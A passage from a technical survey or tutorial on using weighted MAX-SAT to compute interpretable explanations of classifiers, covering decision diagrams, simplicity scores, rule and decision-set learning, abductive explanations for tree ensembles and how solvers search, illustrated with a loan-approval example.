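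| Tests in the tree | Reward for unused nodes | Reward for predicates | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 × 5 = 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Time and position | 3 × 5 = 15 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 22 |
| Clouds | 4 × 5 = 20 | 1 | 21 |

Joshi and colleagues describe the formula as putting size first and using predicates to separate trees of the same size. But in the last two rows, the tree with two well-liked tests scores higher than the tree with one disliked test. The formula does guarantee that adding a node to a tree without changing its other tests lowers the score. To make every smaller tree outrank every larger one with these weights, an unused node would have to be worth more than 16 points, because a tree with four cloud tests must still outscore one with five time tests. Users may not want this, since a single node on clouds has six branches and some readers may prefer two easy questions.

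### Why the best total is Pareto-optimal

Torfah and colleagues show in their Theorem 1 that the solver's result is Pareto-optimal. The solver maximizes the total a × c + b × e, where c is a diagram's correctness, e is its simplicity score, and a and b are positive. If another diagram dominated the optimum, it would score at least as high on both measures and strictly higher on at least one. Since a and b are positive, its total would then be higher, which is impossible because no diagram has a higher total than the optimum.

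The proof in the paper's appendix ends with a stronger conclusion than this. It infers from the optimality of the sum that no other interpretation has "c' > c or e' > e". The optimum would then be the best diagram on both scores, which the paper's airplane example contradicts. Of the three airplane diagrams, the middle one has the highest sum, 0.90 + 0.89 = 1.79, but one of the others is more correct and the third is simpler. The optimality of the sum implies only that no other diagram is at least as good on both scores and better on one, which is enough to prove the theorem.

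Both weights must be positive, although the paper's definition of weighted MAX-SAT also allows zero weights. If the auditor allowed four nodes and set w to 0, a four-node diagram with an unnecessary test would tie with the three-node diagram at 20 matches. The solver could then return the longer diagram, even though the shorter one dominates it.

The guarantee also applies only to the scores that the soft clauses add up. With a weight of 3 on approved applications, the best single-node diagram approves everyone with a steady income. This diagram is Pareto-optimal for weighted correctness. Under plain correctness, however, the equally simple diagram that denies everybody dominates it, because that diagram matches 15 samples and this one matches only 14.

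The theorem guarantees little when the simplicity score is badly chosen, as the diagram that tests A three times shows. Under the weights that produced it, this diagram is Pareto-optimal, with a simplicity score of 12 against 6 for a single node on A. But the single node gives the same answers with one test, so a reader who counts nodes would consider the diagram plainly worse.

### Explanations that no weighting selects

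Every optimum is Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal explanations are not the optimum for any choice of weights. In the loan example, the best diagrams with one, two and three nodes match 15, 17 and 20 samples. Without predicate rewards, and with a reward of w per unused node, their totals are:

| Reward w | One node: 15 + 2w | Two nodes: 17 + w | Three nodes: 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 18 | 20 |
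| 2 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| 2.5 | 20 | 19.5 | 20 |
| 3 | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 23 | 21 | 20 |

The three-node diagram is best when w is below 2.5, the single node is best when w is above 2.5, and the two tie at 2.5. The two-node diagram is never best, because it beats the single node only when w is below 2 and beats the three-node diagram only when w is above 3. It is still Pareto-optimal, since no diagram with one or two nodes matches more than 17 samples. A solver reaches the same result by comparing the total weight of the soft clauses that each diagram breaks, which is 5 for the single node, 3 + w for two nodes and 2w for three.

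The two-node diagram never wins because the second node adds two matches and the third adds three, so any w low enough to justify the second node also justifies the third. If the gains came in the opposite order, with 15, 18 and 20 matches, the two-node diagram would win for every w between 2 and 3. On a plot of matches against nodes, a weighted total can single out only diagrams that lie above the straight line between their neighbours. Here that line is at 17.5 matches for two nodes, and the two-node diagram has only 17.

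The auditor might have liked the missed diagram best. At w = 2.6, the auditor receives a single "deny" node that covers every application, and at w = 2.4, the full rule with three tests. Very few people could say in advance whether a node is worth 2.4 or 2.6 samples to them.

Reweighting the samples does not help much here. With a weight of 3 on approvals, the best diagrams with one, two and three nodes score 24, 27 and 30, so each additional node adds 3. If the penalty per node, w, is also 3, all three diagrams tie and the solver may return any of them. At any other value of w, the two-node diagram is not optimal.

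The weight is easier to choose for the airplane diagrams. Suppose a user maximises correctness + λ × simplicity score, where λ is the relative weight of simplicity. Of the three diagrams with published scores, the middle one has the highest total for every λ between about 0.22 and 4.83, so the user can get it without choosing the weight carefully.

Torfah and colleagues advise against relying on a single weighted objective mainly because it can miss explanations. They argue that trying many weights does not solve this, since there are infinitely many combinations and several may lead to the same explanation. When they tried 15 weights in MinDS, a tool that learns sets of rules with one weighted objective, the results had no counterpart to some of the decision diagrams their own method had found. This comparison is not conclusive, because MinDS searches for a different form of model and other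 weights might have produced some of the missing explanations. The loan example avoids both problems, since no value of w makes the two-node diagram the only optimum. A search that sets limits on the simplicity score can still find that diagram.

### Whether a simpler score means easier reading

The theorem takes the simplicity score as given. Experiments with readers support the preference for small models only in part.

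*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) provides the most detailed evidence on trees. Its online survey had 98 questions about trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and birds. Sixty-nine data-mining researchers, other IT specialists and students took part, and 52 of them answered every question. In some tasks, participants used a tree to classify an animal or check a statement, while the software recorded their time and whether they were right. In another, they rated the difficulty of 11 trees with 3 to 11 leaves on a five-step scale.

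The average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes including leaves, and 0.57 with the depth of the tree. When participants compared a tree of 4 leaves with one of 10, over 90% found the smaller one more comprehensible. Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending these results to large trees, since even the hardest tree in the survey had an average rating below "difficult to comprehend". The correlations are also based on only 11 trees.

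For trees of yes/no tests, counting test nodes is as good as counting leaves, because the number of leaves is always one higher. The two counts diverge when predicates have more outcomes. A node on time of day, which has three outcomes, adds two leaves to a tree, while a node on clouds, which has six, adds five. The airplane weights of Joshi and colleagues happen to reflect this, since each weight equals seven minus the predicate's number of outcomes. The penalty for a node therefore rises in step with the number of leaves it adds. In their car evaluation benchmark, all six predicates have weight 3, although some have three outcomes and others four. With five permitted nodes, the score is then 20 − m. A user who trusts the survey would want to lower the weights of the predicates with four outcomes.

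A count of nodes also doesn't measure how many tests a reader must follow to reach a particular answer. Piltaver and colleagues found that the depth of the leaf a question concerned had the strongest effect on response time and perceived difficulty. In the classification task, greater depth significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons. The number of leaves mattered much less in that task, since a person classifying one animal reads only one path through the tree. A rejected loan applicant also needs only one path, whereas an auditor who wants to know the bank's whole policy has to read every branch. The MAX-SAT score for size does not reward a diagram for deciding most cases after two tests.

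Larger trees mostly slowed people down rather than making them less accurate. Participants classified animals correctly 97.6% of the time, and the tree's structure had little effect on this figure. Accuracy fell to 72.8% when they had to do the harder task of discovering an unusual property of a class from the tree. Data-mining experts reached 89% in that task and students 64%, so the same tree can be harder for some audiences than for others.

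Experiments with other kinds of models also link a model's size to how quickly people can use it. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 66 students each used one model from each of five rule-learning methods to predict two cases. They understood and used the models from the paper's own method in less than half the time they needed for those from two older methods, CBA and Ripper. But the paper's models were smaller and more compactly written, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) varied the features of an explanation separately. Participants checked whether an output was consistent with an input and an explanation. Every increase in complexity made them slower and less satisfied, and new concepts and additional lines added more time than longer lines or repeated terms.

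Other findings favor larger models. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reviews the literature and calls the results on size "limited and conflicting". It cites an experiment with 100 students in which larger models did not reduce understanding and may have improved it, because they showed more steps and more attributes for each decision. It also cites Kononenko (1993), in which medical experts rejected a decision tree algorithm's rules as too short. An expert who normally considers ten symptoms may have good reason to distrust a rule that uses two, even if it is easy to follow. Understanding a rule is different from finding it believable, and a reward for unused nodes helps at most with understanding.

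The form of a model can affect people's decisions even if its content stays the same. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, showed people the same model as a logical rule and as a sum of points. People relied more on the points but made more serious errors with them. When the experimenters replaced the whole-number points with fractions, which made the sum look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the logical rule. The simpler-looking form led to worse decisions in this study. A simplicity score that depends only on nodes and predicates cannot capture this effect.

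The newest of these studies, *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026), starts from a formula that predicts loan defaults by multiplying powers of 42 features. It simplifies the formula step by step, for example to a rule with seven features that states only whether each should be high or low. Finance and risk professionals and AI researchers found the simplified versions more readable, but their preferences among the forms varied with their profession. In tests on four financial data sets, agreement with the original formula could fall faster than the ability to predict defaults, so a simplified rule may remain a good classifier but be a poor account of the model it came from. The correctness clauses guard against this because they reward agreement with the classifier rather than with the true outcomes.

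One defence of the simplicity score is that users choose its weights, and it is not meant to measure understanding in general. A bank's risk officers and its customers can choose different weights. This answers the objection that no single formula suits all readers, but it does not help users who cannot tell which weights express what they want. The jump between w = 2.4 and w = 2.6 in the loan example shows how much can depend on the choice.

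Weights could also come from measurements instead of introspection. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, trained people to recognise suspected cancer cases with the help of different decision trees and recorded how well they understood the trees. They used the results to build a model that predicts comprehension from a tree's characteristics, and used this model to choose a tree for new users. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, understanding and classification performance improved significantly. A MAX-SAT user could do the same if the fitted score is a weighted sum of properties that Boolean variables can represent, such as the number of nodes or the predicates used.

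## Rules, decision sets and explanations of single predictions

Researchers have used the same division into hard and soft clauses to find explanations other than decision diagrams, including single rules, sets of rules, and short lists of features that guarantee one particular prediction. The hard clauses and the balance that the weights must strike differ for each form of explanation.

### Finding a single rule

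Malioutov and Meel (2018), in *MLIC*, look for one rule that separates two classes. Their features are yes/no statements. A numeric feature becomes a series of comparisons, such as "age at least 30" and "age below 30", usually with ten cut-offs. A rule consists of k groups of features, and an input satisfies it if it has at least one feature from every group. The variable in(f,g) is true if feature f belongs to group g, and err(s) is true if the rule may misclassify sample s. The encoding then needs three kinds of clauses:

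| Condition | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| ¬in(f,g) | soft | 1 |
| ¬err(s) | soft | λ |
| ¬err(s) → (s is in the target class ↔ s has a feature from every group) | hard | |

The solver minimises

cost = number of literals in the rule + λ × number of misclassified samples

where each use of a feature in a group counts as one literal. The parameter λ is the number of literals that the user would accept to avoid one error.

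A user may prefer a rule that lists conditions which must all hold. To get one, the user swaps the two classes, runs the same search and negates the result. In the loan example, the auditor would look for one group of features such that the bank denies everyone who has at least one of them. There are six features: A, B, C and their opposites. The clauses for two of the five inputs are:

```
approved (A, B and C hold):               err ∨ ¬in(A)

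err ∨ ¬in(B)

err ∨ ¬in(C)

too much debt (A, B and not-C hold):      err ∨ in(A) ∨ in(B) ∨ in(not-C)
```

The other three inputs need one clause each, so 7 hard clauses and 11 variables describe the whole problem. The group {not-A, not-B, not-C} satisfies all of them without an error, and its negation is the bank's actual rule. The best rules of each length have these costs:

| Rule for approval | Literals | Errors | Cost at λ = 0.2 | Cost at λ = 1 |
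|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everybody | 0 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| A | 1 | 6 | 2.2 | 7 |
| A and B | 2 | 3 | 2.6 | 5 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The full rule is optimal for every λ above 1/3. The trivial rule with the lowest penalty approves everybody, whereas the simplest diagram denied everybody, so the form of the explanation affects which uninformative answer poorly chosen weights produce.

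Malioutov and Meel penalise every literal instead of rewarding preferred ones. A useless literal therefore always raises the total penalty, so the solver does not pad the rule as it padded the diagram that tested steady income three times. A user who likes a feature can lower its penalty. The paper also proposes counting distinct features with one soft clause per feature, which joins ¬in(f,1), …, ¬in(f,k) with "or". But this clause breaks only if the feature appears in all k groups. Counting distinct features correctly takes an extra variable per feature that is true whenever the feature appears in any group, and a soft clause that penalises that variable being true.

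Malioutov and Meel prove that raising λ never shortens the optimal rule and never increases its errors on the samples. Let the optimal rule for λ₁ have s₁ literals and e₁ errors, and the optimal rule for a larger λ₂ have s₂ literals and e₂ errors. Since each rule is optimal for its own λ,

s₁ + λ₁e₁ ≤ s₂ + λ₁e₂ and s₂ + λ₂e₂ ≤ s₁ + λ₂e₁

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(e₂ − e₁) ≤ 0, so e₂ is at most e₁. The first inequality then implies that s₁ is at most s₂. A user can therefore raise or lower λ and know which way the rule will change, provided that the solver finishes.

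The experiments used nine public data sets, with one to three groups per rule and λ set to 1 or 10. The table compares held-out accuracy with that of the best of five other classifiers, including random forests and nearest neighbours. It also compares the median number of literals with that of RIPPER, a greedy rule learner.

| Data set | Samples | Binary features | MLIC accuracy | Best other accuracy | MLIC literals | RIPPER literals |
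|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 49,990 | 1,050 | 0.958 | 0.965 | 15 | 78.5 |
| Adult (income) | 32,560 | 262 | 0.755 | 0.866 | 51.5 | 74.5 |
| Credit card | 30,000 | 334 | 0.820 | 0.822 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Tom's Hardware | 28,170 | 830 | 0.969 | 0.977 | 4 | 57.5 |
| PIMA (diabetes) | 760 | 134 | 0.736 | 0.774 | 9 | 5 |
| Blood transfusion | 740 | 64 | 0.797 | 0.788 | 4 | 6 |
| WDBC (breast cancer) | 560 | 540 | 0.946 | 0.961 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
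| Ionosphere | 350 | 564 | 0.889 | 0.926 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Parkinson's | 190 | 392 | 0.895 | 0.921 | 6 | 6.5 |

The short rule loses little accuracy on most of these data sets, with Adult as the clear exception. On the four largest data sets and PIMA, the solver reached the 2,000-second limit and returned the best rule it had found. Those five rules are not proven optimal, so the theorem about λ does not apply to them. The time limit is probably part of the reason the rule for Tom's Hardware has only four literals. That rule misclassifies about 3% of the data, or some 870 samples, and even at λ = 1, adding a literal would improve the objective if it removed two of these errors.

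### Solving the samples in batches

The time limit led Ghosh and Meel (2020), in *IMLI*, to split the samples. The formula in MLIC grows with the number of samples, and they observed that solving time grew faster than the square of the formula's size. Many small problems should then take much less time than one large one. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the samples into p batches of equal size.
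2. Solve the first batch exactly as in MLIC.
3. For the next batch, reverse the soft clause of every literal in the current rule, from ¬in(f,g) to in(f,g). All other clauses follow the same pattern as before.
4. Solve this batch, and remove redundant cut-offs from the new rule. For example, "at least 25 or at least 50" becomes "at least 25".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the last batch, whose rule is the result.

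After the first batch, the solver penalises changes to the previous rule instead of the rule's length. Dropping an old literal and adding a new one each carry a penalty of 1, so the solver minimises the number of changes plus λ times the errors in the current batch.

The loan samples show why this helps. Suppose the auditor uses λ = 2 and two batches of ten applicants. The first batch has three approved applicants, three with too much debt, one with an unsteady income, and three who fail every test. The best rule for this batch is "A and C". The second has two approved applicants, three with a missed payment, two with an unsteady income, and three who fail every test. On its own, the second batch would give "A and B", which ignores debt. If the auditor starts from "A and C" instead, the best solution keeps C and adds B, which counts as one change and gives the bank's full rule.

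The same mechanism preserves mistakes. If C had reflected a coincidence in the first batch, the solver would still have kept it, because nothing in the second batch made it worth removing. Later batches can also undo good choices. In Ghosh and Meel's example, with four batches of iris flowers, the rule's upper limit for petal width changes from 1.8 to 1.5 centimetres and back to 1.8. Although the solution for each batch is optimal, the final rule need not be optimal for all samples together, or even Pareto-optimal.

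In return, the method is fast. Its average time was at most a minute on each of nine data sets with 195 to 49,999 samples, while MLIC exceeded a limit of 1,000 seconds on six of them. On the Ionosphere data, the time fell from 917 seconds to 0.5 seconds. Part of this difference may come from the solvers, since Ghosh and Meel chose the best-suited solver for each method, MaxHS for MLIC and Open-WBO for their own.

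The paper's results show a small loss of accuracy with this speed-up, although the abstract describes it as "without loss of accuracy". MLIC was on average 1.12 percentage points more accurate on test data and 3.09 points more accurate in cross-validation. On the WDBC data, test accuracy fell from 94.0% to 89.7%. The new rules were shorter on six of the nine data sets and longer on the other three. More batches gave shorter rules but lower accuracy in cross-validation, so the number of batches is another setting that trades accuracy for shorter rules.

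λ also no longer has a predictable effect. On the Parkinson's data, a higher λ led to shorter rules, the opposite of what the theorem guarantees for a single exact search. Accuracy on new data rose and fell without a pattern. A user therefore cannot rely on λ to get a somewhat more correct rule.

One of the published rules also shows that the number of literals may be a poor measure of readability. For the Adult data, the rule predicts a high income if 28 conditions hold, and 11 of them each exclude one country of origin, such as Hungary or Laos. Some of these conditions may be left over from earlier batches, since the method keeps old literals unless there is a reason to drop them.

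*An incremental MaxSAT-based model to learn interpretable and balanced classification rules* (Ferreira Júnior and Rocha, 2024) addresses a different weakness, which is that minimising the total number of literals can produce one long rule next to several short ones. Its variant, IMLIB, gives every rule a fixed number of slots, l. Hard clauses require each slot to hold exactly one feature or stay empty, and each rule to have at least one feature. Soft clauses favour empty slots and correct classification. The samples again come in batches.

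The weights differ slightly from the paper's stated objective, which is the number of features plus λ times the number of errors. A filled slot breaks two soft clauses of weight 1, so each feature adds 2 to the penalty. A sample that the rules wrongly accept adds λ for every rule that accepts it. The same λ may therefore balance features against errors differently in the two programs.

IMLIB found smaller rule sets than IMLI on all ten test data sets, which had 59 to 8,112 samples. On the mushroom data, the longest rule had 4.3 features on average, compared with 8.2 for IMLI, but accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.97 and training time rose from 0.36 to 2.3 seconds. With the settings that suited IMLI best, IMLIB was at least as accurate on four of the ten data sets and about three points less accurate on the others.

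The design of the comparison favoured the new method. Ferreira Júnior and Rocha only tried values of l below the length of IMLI's longest rule, which guaranteed that the new method's longest rule would be shorter. They then picked the l with the best accuracy on the test data. They did not ask readers whether balanced rules are easier to understand. It is plausible that they are, since the survey by Piltaver and colleagues found that the number of tests behind one answer mattered most for response time, and a cap on rule length limits this number.

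### Decision sets

A rule of the kind that MLIC finds describes one class and leaves everything else to a default. A rejected applicant who asks for a reason can only learn that the rule for approval did not apply. A decision set contains separate if-then rules for each class, in no particular order, so any rule that applies to an input can explain its label. The loan classifier needs four:

- If A, B and C hold, approve.
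- If A fails, deny.
- If B fails, deny.
- If C fails, deny.

In *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, Jinqiang Yu and colleagues count the conditions and add one for each rule's label, which gives a size of 10 here. They argue against counting only rules, because three rules with 100 conditions each are probably harder to understand than five rules with 20 each.

Their encoding writes all the rules one after another in a row of N positions. Each position holds a feature with its required value, a label that ends a rule, or nothing. Other variables record which samples still match the current rule at each position. In the loan example, all 20 samples match at the start, 11 still match after A, 8 after B, and 5 after C. The next position assigns those 5 samples the label "approve". All 20 samples match again at the start of the next rule.

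In the exact version, hard clauses require that every sample reach the end of at least one rule, and that every sample reaching the end of a rule have that rule's label. Each soft clause has weight 1 and is satisfied when a position is unused. If N is too small for any exact decision set, the hard clauses have no solution, and the user retries with a larger N.

The version that allows errors adds a variable for each sample that the decision set misclassifies or leaves without a label. Avoiding such an error has weight 1, and leaving a position unused has weight Λ, which is λ times the number of samples, rounded up. Λ therefore grows with the number of samples, as the penalty for a node in a diagram must.

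Describing both classes gives exact solutions a high penalty. Even with Λ = 1, the four loan rules have a penalty of 10, whereas a single rule that denies everybody has a penalty of 6 (1 for its label and 5 for the misclassified approvals). The optimum is again an explanation that gives no information about the bank's policy.

For their experiments, Yu and colleagues prepared 71 data sets in three ways each and split each version into five parts, which gave 1,065 training sets. With the highest penalty on size, their method solved 1,024 of these within 30 minutes each, and the decision sets had 4.18 literals on average, against 35.14 for RIPPER. Yu and colleagues call the small sizes a striking achievement in view of the method's accuracy. But for more than 400 training sets, the result was a single literal, so it assigned the same label to every input. Such a result fails as an explanation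 of a classifier, even if its accuracy is high.

The published penalty, λ = 0.5, is also hard to reconcile with the results. By the formula, each literal would be penalized as much as errors on half of the samples. A decision set with three literals would then have a higher total penalty than an empty one, yet the solver returned three literals for almost 400 training sets. The program presumably scaled the weights differently, so a user should test the value before using it.

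Exact decision sets were more accurate but harder to find. On the data sets that every tool could solve, their test accuracy averaged 85.89%, compared with 67.42% for the version with errors and 80.50% for RIPPER. The exact method solved only 351 of the 1,065 training sets. An earlier program, MinDS, solved 578 when it minimised only the number of rules, and 398 when it then minimised the literals as well.

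Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, raised the number for minimum-size exact sets to 800 by using each MAX-SAT problem to find only one rule. The hard clauses require the rule to match at least one sample of its class and no samples of any other class, and the soft clauses reward leaving features out. After each solution, a new hard clause requires the next rule to match at least one sample that the rule just found misses. This clause reduced the average number of rules listed per data set from 19,604 to 564. An integer programming solver then chooses the smallest collection of rules that covers every sample.

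The two-stage method still guarantees the smallest exact decision set, because a rule that covers no additional samples cannot improve on a shorter one found before it. However, it cannot accept errors in exchange for a simpler set. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) compares decision sets with decision lists, whose rules apply in a fixed order, and finds that sets are preferable for exact models and lists for models that allow errors.

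### Fitting a classifier's answers instead of true labels

All of these experiments with rules and decision sets used the true labels of public data sets. Malioutov and Meel mention that rules can also stand in for a black box. In that case, the clauses stay the same and err(s) marks a disagreement with the classifier.

The reported accuracies and rule sizes do not apply to explaining a classifier. If a neural network has learned an irregular boundary, describing its predictions could take a much longer rule than describing its training labels. Only an experiment on the classifier's own predictions can show how large the rules have to be.

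An exact fit to true labels may reproduce errors and accidents in the data. A deterministic classifier always gives the same answer for the same input, so samples it has labelled contain no noise of this kind. But they can still contradict one another if the cut-offs are badly placed, as with the auditor's debt limit of 30,000 dollars. The exact methods then have no solution until the user removes some samples. Yu and colleagues, and Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues, remove the samples on the smaller side of each conflict before the search. The calculation of correctness has to include the removed samples, or an "exact" decision set will seem more faithful to the classifier than it is.

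### Features that guarantee one prediction

A person who has received a decision may not need a model of the whole classifier. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. If the bank rejected an applicant because of high debt, the debt alone is enough, while the explanation for an approved applicant needs all three features.

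Samples cannot guarantee that an explanation is correct for all inputs, since one untested input could contradict it. The hard clauses must therefore describe the classifier itself, which requires access to its internal structure. This restricts the method to classifiers that can be represented compactly in logic, such as collections of decision trees. Every acceptable explanation is then correct for all inputs, so the method only has to minimise its length.

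Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2022), in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, study forests in which each tree votes yes or no and the majority wins. Their example has three trees that recognise Cattleya orchids by four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth. The forest classifies a plant with all four features as a Cattleya. Fragrant flowers and sympodial growth are enough to guarantee this result, and no smaller set of features is enough.

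Finding the smallest such set is very hard in general. Even checking whether a given set guarantees the forest's answer is coNP-complete, because the check has to cover every combination of values of the remaining features. Searching for a smallest set adds to this difficulty, and no ordinary MAX-SAT formula of reasonable size is known to encode both the search and the check.

Audemard and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition. A majoritary reason is a set of features that guarantees the votes of more than half of the trees, each tree on its own, and from which no feature can be dropped. For a single tree the check is easy: the chosen features must block every path that leads to the opposite answer. Suppose that keep(f) is true if feature f is in the explanation, and vote(t) is true if the explanation has to guarantee the vote of tree t. For the first two orchid trees, one can write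 the condition as these hard clauses:

```
tree 1:  vote(1) → keep(4)      vote(1) → keep(3)      vote(1) → keep(1)
tree 2:  vote(2) → keep(1) ∨ keep(2)
         vote(2) → keep(2) ∨ keep(4)
```

The third tree has similar clauses, and another condition requires at least two of the three vote variables to be true. Each feature f also has a soft clause ¬keep(f), so the solver looks for the shortest explanation. Keeping features 1, 3 and 4 guarantees the votes of trees 1 and 2 and violates three soft clauses.

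This is one more feature than necessary. If only features 1 and 4 are fixed, the second tree always votes yes, and the first or the third tree also votes yes, depending on the other features. The forest therefore always answers yes, even though no single pair of trees votes yes in every case. In theory, a majoritary reason can contain arbitrarily many unnecessary features.

A simple greedy method finds a majoritary reason, which meets the stricter condition, by dropping one feature at a time. It takes time proportional to the number of features times the size of the forest. Audemard and colleagues report that these reasons were usually slightly shorter than explanations from the looser condition, and that MAX-SAT found much shorter ones. The stricter condition can give shorter explanations because methods for the looser one usually stop at a set from which no feature can be dropped, and such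 a set need not be the smallest. For the orchid, features 2, 3 and 4 form such a set, although features 1 and 4 suffice. The MAX-SAT search can also stop early, because the best solution so far still guarantees the prediction, though it may be longer than necessary.

Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, use the solver for a different task. They explain boosted trees, where each tree adds a positive or negative number to the score of one class and the model predicts the class with the highest total. Their soft clauses represent these numbers, not the length of the explanation. Given a set of features to keep fixed, the solver finds how high another class could score relative to the predicted class. If every other class's score remains lower, fixing those features guarantees the prediction.

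They illustrate this with a small model for iris flowers, with four features, three classes and two trees for each class. One flower with a petal length of 1.4 centimetres scores 0.723 for the species setosa and below zero for the other two. If the petal length stays fixed and the other three features can vary, the score for setosa remains 0.723, versicolor can reach at most 0.361 + 0.280 = 0.641, and virginica stays at −0.416. Petal length alone therefore explains the prediction.

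To find this explanation, the algorithm starts with all four features and tries to remove each in turn. Each attempt takes at most one MAX-SAT problem per rival class, so the flower, with two rival classes, needs at most eight. Every feature in the resulting explanation is needed, but a different order of removal might have led to a shorter explanation. Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues report that their method matched or outperformed earlier exact methods, which had to handle the sums of tree scores as explicit constraints.

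Someone who can only query a classifier could compute such a guarantee from a diagram or rule that imitates it, but the guarantee would be about the imitation and might not hold for the classifier. For example, the two-node loan diagram approves everyone with a steady income and no missed payment, so these two features fully explain an approval by the diagram. They don't guarantee approval by the bank, which rejected three of the eight applicants who had both.

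## How MAX-SAT solvers find the explanation of greatest weight

With three nodes, the loan example has 15,552 permitted assignments, and a computer could try them all. With seven nodes there are about 3.6 trillion, so a MAX-SAT solver must find the lowest-cost diagram without listing the others. Most solvers do this by running a SAT solver many times. Each run settles one yes-or-no question, such as whether any diagram has a cost of at most 5, and the answer determines the next question.

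The loan example is small enough to follow these runs by hand. Let each unused node have a weight of 1 and leave out the rewards for predicates. The root's clause ¬reach(1), which every diagram breaks, stays in this time, so that the cost of a diagram is its number of errors plus its number of nodes. The five inputs get short names:

| Input | Applicants | Soft clause | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
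| good | pass A, B and C (approved) | match(1,good) | 5 |
| debt | fail only C (denied) | match(1,debt) | 3 |
| missed | fail only B (denied) | match(1,missed) | 3 |
| income | fail only A (denied) | match(1,income) | 3 |
| failed | fail all three tests (denied) | match(1,failed) | 6 |

The other soft clauses are ¬reach(1), ¬reach(2) and ¬reach(3), each with a weight of 1. For the best diagrams with one, two and three nodes, the total weights of the falsified soft clauses are 5 + 1 = 6, 3 + 2 = 5 and 0 + 3 = 3.

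### What a SAT solver does with one question

A modern SAT solver builds an assignment step by step. It chooses a value for one variable and then derives every value that the clauses force as a result. If this makes every literal in a clause false, the solver identifies which choices caused the conflict, adds a clause that rules out this combination, and undoes some of the choices. It stops when every variable has a value or when it finds a conflict that doesn't depend on any choice.

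Suppose the question is whether a single node can treat the good, debt and missed applicants correctly. The SAT solver receives this as a list of assumptions, which are values that hold for one run only: reach(2) and reach(3) are false, and the three match variables are true. It might first guess that node 1 tests A. The good and debt applicants all have a steady income, so they follow the same branch, and this branch must lead straight to a label because no other node is in use. But the good applicants need "approve" and the debt applicants need "deny". From this conflict the solver can learn the clause

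```
¬test(1,A) ∨ reach(2) ∨ reach(3) ∨ ¬match(1,good) ∨ ¬match(1,debt)
```

Testing B fails for the same two groups, and testing C fails because the good and missed applicants both have low debt. Since node 1 must test A, B or C, the answer is no. The solver also reports which assumptions it needed to reach that answer, and MAX-SAT solvers rely heavily on this information.

Learned clauses remain valid in later runs because they follow from the hard clauses alone. A MAX-SAT solver can therefore keep one SAT solver running and just change the assumptions or add clauses. According to Bacchus and Järvisalo, SAT solvers handled about 100 variables and 200 clauses in the early 1990s, and more than 10 million variables and 50 million clauses twenty years later. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, though, and solvers can still fail on much smaller formulas.

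A MAX-SAT solver could find the optimum by putting very few questions to a SAT solver. Costs in the loan example lie between 0 and 23, so halving the range each time would take five questions. But some questions take far longer to answer than others, and the three main exact methods differ in which ones they use.

### Improving a known solution

Solution-improving search begins with any diagram and looks for cheaper ones until there are none. Nadel (2025), in *TT-Open-WBO-Inc*, a talk about the solver of that name, gives the steps:

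1. Run the SAT solver on the hard clauses.
2. If it finds a solution, add a constraint that excludes every solution of the same or higher cost, and run it again.
3. If it finds none, the last solution is optimal.

On the loan example, the search may go like this:

| Question | Answer | Diagram found |
|---|---|---|
| Is there any diagram? | yes | deny everybody, cost 6 |
| Is there one with a cost of at most 5? | yes | A, then B, cost 5 |
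| Is there one with a cost of at most 4? | yes | A, B and C, cost 3 |
| Is there one with a cost of at most 2? | no | |

The last run proves that 3 is the minimum. Misclassifying one group of applicants adds at least 3 to the cost, so a diagram with a cost of 2 would have to classify all twenty applicants correctly with at most two nodes. Two tests aren't enough, because the debt, missed and income applicants each differ from the good applicants in only one test, and that test is different for each group.

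The descent could have taken more steps if the first solution had been worse, such as the bank's rule with both labels swapped, which is wrong about everybody and falsifies soft clauses with a total weight of 23. Nadel lists slow progress from a poor starting point as one drawback of the method.

Another drawback is the constraint on the cost. Let err(s) be 1 if the diagram is wrong about input s, and let reach(i) count as 1 if node i is in use. The second question then requires

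5·err(good) + 3·err(debt) + 3·err(missed) + 3·err(income) + 6·err(failed) + reach(1) + reach(2) + reach(3) ≤ 5

A SAT solver accepts only clauses, so the MAX-SAT solver must translate this inequality into clauses. If all weights are equal, it can use a totalizer, a set of clauses that defines new variables for "at least one", "at least two" and so on. The solver can then lower the limit by adding one clause that sets one of these variables to false. But the totalizer for the 333 airplane samples needs more than 50,000 clauses. With unequal weights, the generalised totalizer needs a variable for every sum the weights can produce. Nadel's solver switches to binary addition when this translation would exceed three million clauses.

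In return, every run except the last yields a better explanation than the one before. In the loan example, a user who stops the search after the second run has a usable two-node diagram.

### Raising a lower bound with cores

Core-guided search starts by assuming that a diagram can satisfy every soft clause. It approaches the optimum from below, raising its estimate of the total weight of violated soft clauses only when the SAT solver proves that no diagram can achieve the current estimate. Torfah and colleagues used RC2, a core-guided solver based on a method known as OLL, through the Python library PySAT.

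A core is a set of soft clauses that no solution can satisfy together. In the first run on the loan example, the solver assumes all eight soft clauses. The run fails, and one possible core is {¬reach(1)}, because a hard clause requires the root to be in use. Every diagram therefore violates soft clauses with a total weight of at least 1. The solver removes this clause from the assumptions and raises the lower bound from 0 to 1.

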